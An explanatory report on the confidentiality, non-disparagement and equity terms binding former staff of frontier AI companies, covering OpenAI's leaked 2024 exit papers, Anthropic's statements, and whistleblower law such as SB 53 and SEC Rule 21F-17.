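# What Former Staff of Frontier AI Companies May Still Say: The Evidence on Exit Terms, 2024 to 2026

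## The papers a departing employee signs

Exit terms are the contractual promises that still bind people after they leave an employer. At frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them), these promises can bar a former researcher from describing what happened inside, or from criticising the company at all. Most of the contracts are private, but they drew wide attention in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign sweeping promises of silence or lose equity they had already earned. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower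 Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Four documents

The first paper is the employment contract, which the employee signs on joining in return for the job and its pay. It normally includes a confidentiality clause (often called a nondisclosure agreement, or NDA), a promise not to reveal the employer's non-public information. That promise usually outlasts the job, often with no end date, because trade secrets remain secret after an employee who knows them leaves. Some employers add a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, as Google DeepMind did in London. The human-resources association SHRM describes both clauses as common at hiring, in severance agreements and in legal settlements.

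An equity agreement sets the terms on which an employee receives shares, options or share-like units. The company issues one with the first grant, usually around the start date, and often another with each later grant. The equity then "vests", meaning the employee earns it, over several years of work. The agreement can bind people for as long as they hold the equity. If the company's shares do not trade publicly, this can be years after they leave, because they generally need the company's cooperation to sell.

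The company offers a separation agreement when the employee leaves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, defines it in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) as a contract documenting both parties' rights and responsibilities when the employment ends. The employee typically gets severance pay in exchange for a general release, which waives legal claims against the company, and very often a non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism of it. Amy Spurling, a chief executive with more than two decades in human resources, said in Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* that she had never seen a release agreement without such a clause. The release is normally permanent for the claims it covers, and the ban on criticism can be permanent too. One agreement that a Michigan hospital offered to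 dismissed workers set no time limit on the ban and did not define "disparagement".

US employers often have no duty to pay severance, so they usually offer it in exchange for new promises from the employee. An employee who declines to sign loses the money but keeps the right to sue and to complain. Someone who resigns may not be offered severance, and may leave bound only by the papers they signed earlier. OpenAI's terms were unusual because they put at risk something the employee already owned.

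A former employee may later sign a settlement, agreeing to drop a claim such as discrimination or wrongful dismissal in return for money or some other concession. Settlements often include their own promises of silence, again commonly without an end date, and Fortune notes that in harassment cases these may cover the allegations themselves. A settlement can also replace earlier terms with looser or stricter ones. A leaked separation agreement is therefore good evidence of what a company once asked for, but it may not show what binds a particular person today.

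Omar Ochoa, a Texas lawyer who represents employees, told Fortune that watching and suing an ordinary worker over such an agreement is rarely worth the cost, so the agreement works mainly as a deterrent. Ochoa expected companies to act more often against executives, or where large sums are at stake. A senior AI researcher with valuable equity looks more like an executive than an ordinary worker. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) adds that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company would lose. For the same reason, a company's promise not to enforce a clause protects a former employee less than a release, which is a written statement that the person is no longer bound by it.

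### Confidentiality and criticism

A confidentiality clause restricts statements according to where the information came from, while a non-disparagement clause restricts statements that reflect badly on the company. An admiring post about an unreleased model breaches only the confidentiality clause, but an essay calling the company careless can breach the non-disparagement clause even if it draws entirely on the company's own press releases. Truth is a defence to a defamation suit, but generally not to a claim that someone broke a promise to keep quiet. Bullock and Arnold describe OpenAI's 2024 terms as ruling out criticism indefinitely, even criticism based on publicly known facts.

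Spurling calls the NDA the stricter of the two. Fortune's article adds that a non-disparagement agreement is not a gag order, because employees can usually still speak about discrimination or illegal conduct. That may be fair for a laid-off worker with an ordinary grievance, but it fits AI companies badly, because safety researchers often object to conduct that is lawful but dangerous.

A non-disparagement clause can be one-sided, binding only the employee, or mutual, with the company also promising not to criticise the employee. Spurling recommends asking for mutual terms, which are valuable to someone who fears a bad reference or a hostile press statement. They do nothing for the public, because the former employee is just as silent and now also risks losing the company's promise by reopening the matter.

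Some agreements also require the signatory to keep the agreement itself secret. This clause causes the most difficulty for anyone tracking exit terms, because it makes the public evidence unreliable. If 50 people leave a company and none of them mentions a ban on criticism, it may be that nobody signed one, or that all 50 did and also promised not to say so. The cases that become public come disproportionately from people who refused to sign, obtained a release or leaked the papers, and their terms may not be typical. Secrecy also weakens the bargaining position of departing employees, because they cannot find out which terms earlier leavers got removed.

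### What no contract can lawfully prevent

The law protects certain reports of wrongdoing or danger, called protected disclosures, whatever the contract says. Careful employers include a carve-out, which is wording that exempts these reports from a clause. Whether a report qualifies depends heavily on who receives it.

US securities law has the most developed rule. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) bars anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, and it expressly covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The SEC applied the rule to Foot Locker on 22 May 2026. About 148 departing employees had signed separation agreements that let them talk to the agency but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC found a violation and imposed a $148,000 penalty, roughly $1,000 per signatory, although it knew of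 no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the term or the term had stopped anyone from reporting. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) links the finding to the SEC's long-held position that wording alone can have a chilling effect.

The rule also applies to private companies. Troutman Pepper (2023) reported that Monolith Resources, a privately held technology and energy company, paid $225,000 over its separation agreements. Nor is the rule limited to exit papers. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023) lists cases over codes of conduct and training materials. But the rule covers only reports about possible securities violations, which may include misleading investors about a dangerous model but probably not merely building one.

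California has both a general whistleblower law and one specific to AI developers. The general law, *California Labor Code § 1102.5*, forbids employers to adopt policies that stop employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the authorities. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars them from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of more than 50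 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the act's protections. Nobody yet knows how many employees the act covers. It does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for breaching the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the act. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent. Its definition of a covered employee also does not mention former staff, which leaves some doubt about whether it protects someone who makes a report long after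 leaving. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public-records requests, and outsiders will see only anonymised, aggregated information about them in annual reports due from January 2027.

No federal statute yet specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. Grassley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance agreements and NDAs deters people from coming forward. The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security even where nobody has broken a law, and it would make any contractual waiver of that right unenforceable. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris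 Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the proposals on 20 August 2026.

The federal government still has separate whistleblower rules for separate regulators. In October 2026 three House members proposed a bill that would add another set, covering people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

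European law is somewhat more generous. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers former workers and requires member states to ensure that no agreement can waive its protections. It applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. In the UK, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and a disclosure about a danger to someone's health or safety can qualify even if no law was broken. Both regimes protect disclosure to the press or public in limited circumstances. The directive does so, for example, when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report. Both protect only disclosures of information, so they don't cover a bare opinion that a company is reckless.

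Criticism itself has little protection anywhere on this list. The main American exception is labour law. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled, in the Michigan hospital's case, that merely offering severance in exchange for a broad waiver of labour rights is unlawful. SHRM notes that the ruling excludes supervisors and protects only speech about labour disputes. The ruling also reversed two of the board's decisions from 2020, so it is risky to rely on.

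### One researcher, four statements

A safety researcher leaving a frontier AI company in California might already be bound by a confidentiality clause in the employment contract. To receive severance, the researcher might also sign a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause and a clause that keeps the agreement itself secret.

| What the researcher wants to do | Clause that reaches it | Where the law overrides the clause |
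|---|---|---|
| (a) Call the company reckless, citing public facts | Non-disparagement | Rarely; US labour law may help a non-supervisor speaking about a labour dispute |
| (b) Reveal an unpublished test result to a journalist | Confidentiality, and non-disparagement if the result is damaging | Not under SB 53 or the pending federal bill; sometimes under EU or UK law, where it applies |
| (c) Give the same result to a regulator | Confidentiality, on its face | Often, if the regulator and the subject both fit a statute |
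| (d) Say that an exit agreement exists | The secrecy clause | No general right to tell the public; a report to a regulator may qualify if the agreement is itself unlawful |

Without the separation agreement, a former employee could make statements (a) and (d), provided that the papers they signed on joining did not ban criticism. Statement (b) would still be a breach.

The conditions on (c) may exclude warnings about serious dangers. Bullock and Arnold imagine a safety test showing that a new model, once a user gets around its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. That is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. LawAI also points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes attacks directed by a human, whatever their scale. A researcher who took the result to the Attorney General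 purely as a warning might therefore have no protection.

Employees have another route to protection if their company has annual revenue above $500 million, which puts it in SB 53's stricter tier, and has misdescribed how it follows its own published safety framework. That misdescription violates SB 53, and California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation. The federal bill would remove much of the need for this route, since it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

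Outsiders would most like to hear statement (d), which may reveal nothing about the company's technology. If the agreement obstructs reports to the SEC, the researcher can tell the SEC, because the obstruction may itself violate securities law. Telling a reporter, or a colleague who is about to resign, still breaches the secrecy clause unless the company grants a release.

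## OpenAI's exit papers, as leaked in 2024

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's exit terms comes from two reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote for the news site Vox in May 2024. The first appeared on 17 May, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, co-leaders of one of the company's safety teams, resigned and at first said little about why. That report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), described an exit agreement that barred former staff from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

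The second report followed on 22 May. By then Piper had hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and Vox published the most important ones, including three versions of the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff. The contract is as strict as she reported on most points and a little more qualified on others.

### What the release prohibited

In one of the three versions, OpenAI (2024) confirmed the employee's resignation in a letter and supplied a contract headed "General Release". In much of the contract, the employee waived a wide range of legal claims, including claims over pay, retaliation, defamation and whistleblowing. Paragraphs 10 to 14 contain the promises of silence.

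Paragraph 14 bans criticism. The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, its directors or its equity holders. The ban applies to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A lawyer might use that qualifier to defend a measured technical critique, though few people would risk their savings on that argument. The paragraph has no exception for true statements or public facts. It also has no end date, which is why Piper described the ban as lasting for life. OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee.

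Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". The employee could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of them repeated the terms. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. The wording in this version covers the "terms and monetary settlement amount", so saying only that an agreement existed might not have been a violation. But telling a reporter "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" would have disclosed a term.

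Paragraph 12 restates the duty of confidentiality very broadly. The protected information includes "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies", and disclosing any of it requires written consent from the chief operating officer. The paragraph also keeps in force the confidentiality agreement from the employee's first day. Even if the ban on criticism were removed, therefore, a former researcher could not describe much of what happened inside the company.

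Paragraph 14 also forbade the employee to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors, and readers disagreed about what that covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), an online post about the agreements, first interpreted it as covering anything that would harm the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only stopped people from taking those relationships for themselves, and a note added to the post acknowledged that he might be right.

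Paragraph 5 of the contract still allowed the employee to give information to any state or federal agency, and paragraph 14 exempted labour-law rights and compliance with court orders. But the employee waived any money from OpenAI that might result from an agency's investigation. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements.

### How signing became the condition for keeping equity

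In exchange for these promises, OpenAI offered to let employees keep equity they had already earned, whereas other employers offer severance pay. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something of value, called "consideration". OpenAI's contribution appears in the first paragraph of the release: "Employee will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

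OpenAI could make this demand because of the agreements governing its equity, which applied to staff long before they resigned. Employees received units in a holding company, Aestas Management Company, linked to units in a second company, Aestas, LLC. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of the units vested on the first anniversary and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Section 7.5(c) of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) required a departing holder to sign a general release of claims within 60 days. Otherwise the units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero (0)", effective from the date of departure, and the holder had to return any payments received on them since that date.

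A recruit who read that clause would probably have expected an ordinary waiver of claims, but the agreement did not stop OpenAI from adding a ban on criticism. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and the agreement barred OpenAI only from using it to remove the holder's right to indemnification, certain overdue payments, or rights over things that happened after the departure.

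OpenAI's right to add a promise of future silence to the waiver is open to dispute. A former employee could say that they had agreed only to sign a waiver, and that a promise of silence does not release any claim. OpenAI could answer that it had reserved the right to choose the waiver's form. The argument was of limited use to someone with a few days to decide and perhaps most of their wealth at stake.

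OpenAI triggered the clause in the resignation letter by declaring the employee a "Withdrawn Member" as of the last day of work. That status started the 60 days, and OpenAI told the employee to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". Paragraph 11 of the release added a second threat by entitling OpenAI, if it proved a breach, to recover whatever the employee had received under the agreement, expressly including equity, plus its legal fees. Because the employee had received their own vested units, a single critical interview years later could have put all of them at risk.

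Any dispute over these clauses would have gone to arbitration in San Francisco. Arbitration is normally private, so the absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that OpenAI never tried to enforce the clauses.

### Deadlines and share sales

In practice, people had much less than 60 days. Paragraph 24 made the release "null and void" unless the employee signed within seven days, and anyone who missed that date needed OpenAI to issue new papers before the 60 days ran out. Vox reviewed two cases with the seven-day limit. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. When a second employee asked for two more weeks, a representative wrote back that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". The same contract required the employee to confirm that they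 were signing without duress and had been advised to consult a lawyer.

Most former employees gave in, according to Piper. One refused the first set of papers and sought legal advice. In the next set, OpenAI replaced the threat of cancellation with another: "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". A tender event, or tender offer, is a sale that a private company arranges so that holders of its equity can sell it for cash. Holders could not transfer OpenAI's units without the company's consent, so someone shut out of every tender offer could own units worth millions of dollars and have no way to sell them.

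The Aestas, LLC agreement supported this threat too. Section 7.9 let the manager, another OpenAI company, choose "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate" in a sale. Section 7.8(g) let OpenAI buy out a former employee's interest at any time for its fair market value, which would end the person's share in any later growth.

Vox also reported a clause that allowed the company to reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it dismissed. The Aestas, LLC agreement is narrower. Section 7.5(d) applies only when OpenAI removes a holder on certain grounds, which include "Cause" and a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company". An employer might try to use the second ground against a public critic, but it would have to make that finding in good faith. Vox may have been describing the parallel agreement for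 Aestas Management Company, whose terms could differ.

When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used or planned to use exclusion from share sales, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". The statement covered price, but not how much they could sell or when. OpenAI had held three tender rounds by then, the first in 2021, and former staff typically sold months after current staff, according to a June 2024 CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024). In at least two rounds, according to the same report, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

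OpenAI told staff that same month that current and former employees would participate equally in future sales (Fortune, 2024). This largely met the complaint, but it was a change of policy. Unless OpenAI also amended the agreement, the manager still had discretion over who could sell.

### Altman's apology and the signatures

OpenAI first responded on the day of Piper's first report or soon after. A spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone didn't sign a release. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

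Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that later leaked that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago". OpenAI representatives had been pressing departing employees over their equity by email that spring, but it is unclear whether this was before or after the team noticed the provision.

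Piper's second report set these statements beside the names on the leaked papers.

| Document | Reported signatories | What the document did |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas, LLC agreement, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, as chief executive | Cancelled vested units if the holder signed no release within 60 days; let the manager choose who could sell |
| Letter confirming the resignation, 2024 | Diane Yoon, then vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon | Told the employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
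| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer | Banned criticism, kept the terms secret and let OpenAI recover equity after a breach |

Altman signed the Aestas, LLC agreement three times, once for the managing company and twice for the members, under a power of attorney held by the managing company. His signatures show that he approved the agreement and had the chance to read it, but not that he read section 7.5(c), which is on page 51 of a dense legal document. Chief executives routinely sign contracts they know only from a lawyer's summary. However, this contract governed a large part of what his staff expected to earn, and the clause has its own heading, "Release of Claims".

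Whether Altman's signature contradicts his denial also depends on what he meant by "this". Section 7.5(c) requires a general release and does not ban criticism, so he would not have learned about the gag, the seven-day deadline or the emails by reading it. He would have learned that people could lose vested units for failing to sign a release, which is the provision his apology was about. His signature contradicts him if he meant that he was unaware of the provision itself, because he had signed it 13 months earlier, but not if he meant the way OpenAI staff were using it.

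Yoon and Kwon would have had more trouble overlooking the 60-day condition in the resignation letter, because the letter is short and states the condition in a plain sentence in the middle. But companies often reuse signatures on form letters. This letter gives Kwon's title as general counsel, although he was chief strategy officer by May 2024, so the signature block may have come from an older letter. The release's signature block has Lightcap's name and title, but the evidence that he signed copies comes from Vox's reporting.

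OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the Aestas documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon instead apologised for the distress caused to former staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took employees' questions about the agreements at a meeting on 22 May, but does not give their answers.

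Gizmodo wrote that the same documents suggested Altman did know, while Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) said only that he may have known. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files. Aqel's *NDAs, Leaks, Lies & More* (2025) summarizes the files as showing that Altman approved the agreements that punished people for speaking out. Altman's 2023 signature supports that description for the equity clause, but not for the ban on criticism, which was in a separate contract with Lightcap's name on it.

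Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity, may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without the company's record of who holds which units. OpenAI told Vox in a statement that it had taken no vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some people had refused and that OpenAI had not applied its cancellation clause to them. At least one person who refused, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, believed at the time that he had given up his equity. OpenAI did not need to cancel anything for the threat to work, because people who believed it signed. Piper points out that OpenAI could have locked someone out of every share sale and still truthfully said that it had clawed nothing back.

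### How far the leaked papers can be trusted

The papers are about as well authenticated as a leak can be. Altman and Kwon both acknowledged the equity provision, and OpenAI apologised and changed its forms. The papers also give the exact wording, which matters because even careful reporting leaves out some of the qualifications, as with the secrecy term and the power to cancel a dismissed employee's units. The emails record what OpenAI's representatives told particular people who hesitated, which no contract could show.

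The leaked papers are much weaker evidence of how many people signed, since a blank form doesn't record that. Piper says most former employees gave in, but provides no number. The explicit threat about tender offers comes from papers sent to one former employee, and it is unclear whether OpenAI sent the same wording to others.

The papers also give little evidence of how the terms changed over time. Kwon dated the equity provision to 2019, but the leaked Aestas, LLC agreement is a restatement from 2023, and the letter and release described here are from 2024. Someone who left in 2020 could have signed something milder or harsher. The forms seem to have varied: Vox published three versions, and in the one described here paragraphs 4 and 8 are "intentionally left blank", as happens when lawyers delete clauses from a longer template. Some people may also have negotiated their own terms. Bloomberg's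 *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that when OpenAI released former staff from these clauses on 23 May, it made an exception for mutual ones. The leaked release is one-sided, so anyone with a mutual clause had a different contract.

OpenAI's letter of 23 May lifted the ban on criticism for most former staff, so a contract from early 2024 cannot show what binds its signatory today. In his apology on X five days earlier, Altman promised to leave people's equity alone but did not lift the ban, and paragraph 19 of the release allowed changes only through "a writing signed by the Parties". He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

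## What companies have promised in writing

OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May 2024, five days after Altman's apology, and freed most of them to criticise the company. Anthropic explained its own agreements in an online statement that summer, and both companies have since published rules for staff who want to report a problem. The exact wording of these documents matters because a company can truthfully announce that it has dropped its ban on criticism while people who signed earlier remain bound by it.

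### OpenAI's letter of 23 May 2024

OpenAI acknowledged in the letter that departing staff might have heard that they had to sign a release containing a non-disparagement clause to keep their vested units. In a passage that Bloomberg quoted, the company wrote that, whether or not they had signed, "OpenAI has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". This mattered most to people who had refused to sign, because they weren't bound by the clause but had good reason to worry about losing their units.

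OpenAI made two different promises about criticism by former staff. CNBC, which saw the letter, reported that the company would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the person had signed. (A non-solicitation term is a promise not to lure away staff or customers.) OpenAI went further in a public statement the same day, which Quartz reprinted, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork" and "release former employees from existing nondisparagement obligations unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

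Under the exception, former staff are still bound if their agreement also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. In a later online discussion, Piper said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was one such person. She thought the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, were probably others, as several of them had left OpenAI to found the company.

OpenAI had no obvious obligation to make this exception for mutual agreements. Either party to such an agreement can normally release the other from its promise, so OpenAI could have let these people speak while still keeping its own promise not to criticise them. It did not explain why it didn't. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, and they also tend to know the most.

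OpenAI did not say how many former employees it had not released. Bloomberg's phrase, "a majority of past employees", could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, but Piper believed it was nearly all. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a letter. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably get one, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI's human resources department released them when they asked.

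Others in the discussion doubted this, pointing out that people who were still bound could not say so. That is a good reason not to infer anything from public silence, but it is a weaker objection to Piper's evidence. Around half a dozen former employees had spoken to her before the release, and all of them later told her they were free. People willing to talk to a journalist while bound would presumably have told her if they still were.

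The release also left the duty of confidentiality in place. The promise about future paperwork covered only "standard" papers, so a specially negotiated exit agreement could still include a ban. OpenAI's assurance that it would cancel no units did not guarantee that former staff could sell them, an issue the company addressed separately in June.

### Anthropic's statement and its follow-up

That summer an online critic reported that Anthropic had also asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who oversaw the company's safety framework at the time, replied publicly.

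McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied such an agreement to vested equity, so a departing employee who refused to sign gave up only the severance. But Anthropic had included the clause by default in its severance agreements, and also in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had started removing the clause from its standard agreements on 1 June 2024, nine days after OpenAI's letter, because it had concluded that using the clause routinely conflicted with its mission.

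McCandlish called these cases "narrow", which is hard to judge without numbers. Employers usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and one person who left Anthropic in mid-2023 reported never receiving such an agreement. McCandlish did not say how many people had received one, or whether any of them had resigned. The contracts outside the United States may have covered a larger share of staff in those countries, because employees sign them on joining. McCandlish did not name the countries or say whether the ban still applied after employees left.

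McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this. The critic disputed the word "unclear", having seen agreements that plainly prohibited any mention of the clause, and a former employee confirmed having signed one. In a follow-up, Anthropic stopped short of a plain admission, writing that it was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". It also wrote that everyone could now disclose having signed, even if a secrecy clause had previously prevented it.

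It is less clear whether the same people may criticise Anthropic. McCandlish wrote that if a past signatory wanted to raise safety concerns, "we welcome that feedback and will not enforce the non-disparagement agreement", but made no equivalent promise about other subjects. A former employee asked whether Anthropic would keep enforcing the agreements for everything except safety, and why it didn't release past employees entirely if it thought the clause was wrong. Anthropic later released this person from the entire agreement, but the person noted that its position on everyone else was still unclear.

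The follow-up also said, in brackets, that Anthropic would "continue to honor all of Anthropic's non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations" in existing agreements, for example mutual ones. This most naturally refers to promises Anthropic itself made, such as a promise not to criticise a departing employee, because a company would enforce a former employee's obligations rather than honour them. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic meant to hold former staff to their side. It does suggest that some mutual agreements exist, and Anthropic did not say that it had given up its rights under them.

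Someone who signed an Anthropic severance agreement in 2023 and never received an individual release can say that the agreement exists and, relying on McCandlish's promise, can criticise the company's safety practices. The 2024 statement does not protect criticism of how Anthropic treats its staff or deals with investors. Some complaints would be hard to classify. An accusation that Anthropic rushed out a model for the revenue could count as a safety concern or as commercial criticism, and Anthropic would make the initial decision.

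Anthropic has since put a version of this promise into its formal safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company will not ban current staff, job candidates or former staff from criticizing it if the ban might stop or deter them from voicing safety concerns in public. If it does offer an agreement with a clause against criticism, the clause will not stop the person from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

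The policy is firmer than the 2024 statement in one respect, because the safety exemption is supposed to be in the contract itself, where the employee can read it before signing. However, it leaves Anthropic free to ban criticism on every other subject. That is compatible with what McCandlish wrote if the company now uses the clause only in negotiated agreements, but the policy contains no such limit. It also leaves the status of older contracts open, because it concerns what Anthropic will "impose" or "offer". It protects disclosure of the clause's existence, but perhaps not of its wording or the sum paid with it.

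Anthropic describes the whole framework as voluntary. Its board can change the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that the framework gives an oversight role. Any change must be public by the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions between February and May 2026, and the July text was the fifth. A former employee who wants to rely on the promise has to check which version is in force.

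### Four kinds of promise

The simplest thing a company can do is delete the nondisparagement clause from its new exit forms, but this protects only people who have yet to sign. In July 2024 OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Washington Post that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms", as quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. That statement would have been true even if OpenAI had not released anyone from terms they had already signed.

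A release ends the obligation, so a former employee could use it as a defense if the company later sued. Under California's Civil Code, a written release is valid even if the person released gives nothing in return, which helps former employees who received theirs unprompted by email. OpenAI's exit contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties, so a lawyer could quibble over an unsigned letter. But that argument would look bad coming from OpenAI after it had announced the release to the press.

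If a company only promises not to enforce a clause, the clause stays in the contract and a former employee who speaks still breaches it. Courts sometimes hold a company to such a promise when someone has reasonably relied on it, but the former employee would have to prove this, possibly in private arbitration and against later managers who never made the promise. The company may also be able to punish a breach without suing, such as by excluding the person from a share sale. Google relies on such a promise for former staff in London, while changing the contracts of new hires, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*.

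Even critics have asked for a promise not to enforce the agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them. In July 2024, members of the U.S. Senate wrote to OpenAI asking it to confirm that it would "not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements" for current and former employees. If OpenAI had simply said yes, that promise would have covered the mutual agreements it had excluded in May, but it would have left all the contracts in place.

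Permission to reveal the agreement lifts the secrecy clause but not the ban on criticism. It is still useful, mainly to other people, such as colleagues who are about to leave or a journalist wondering why a source won't comment. OpenAI's public statement of 23 May did not mention the secrecy clause, although a few former employees publicly confirmed that they had received the letter.

| Promise | Effect on someone who has already signed | Who has made it |
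|---|---|---|
| Delete the clause from new forms | None | OpenAI, for standard exit papers (May 2024); Anthropic, for standard agreements (from June 2024); Google, for new hires' contracts (2026) |
| Release past signatories | Ends the ban | OpenAI, except where the clause was mutual; Anthropic, for at least one individual |
| Promise not to enforce | The ban survives, but the company says it will not use it | OpenAI, in its letter; Anthropic, for safety concerns; Google, for former staff |
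| Allow people to reveal the agreement | Lifts the secrecy only | Anthropic, for everyone who signed |

OpenAI gave most former staff more freedom under old agreements than Anthropic did, because its release covered criticism on any subject. Anthropic was clearer about secrecy. It also had less to undo, because it had never put anyone's earned equity at risk.

### The reporting policies published since

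Both companies have also published whistleblowing policies, which are internal rules on who can report a problem, to whom, and with what protection. These policies have little to do with what a former employee may say in public, though they are often mentioned alongside the changes to exit agreements.

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). That report is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders and campaigns for companies to publish these policies. The first version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2024) was three pages long and defined the company's personnel as officers, employees and extended workers. It did not mention NDAs, non-disparagement clauses or people who have left. It did say that OpenAI does not prohibit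 "anyone" from reporting to the SEC or to other agencies that enforce the law, and "anyone" presumably includes former staff.

The revised policy, dated 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), is much fuller. It makes AI safety concerns a separate category, so an employee can report a danger that breaks no law or company rule. Under the policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company first. The outside authorities now include Congress, which was not on the 2024 list of agencies that enforce the law, and the California Attorney General, whose hotline takes reports under SB 53.

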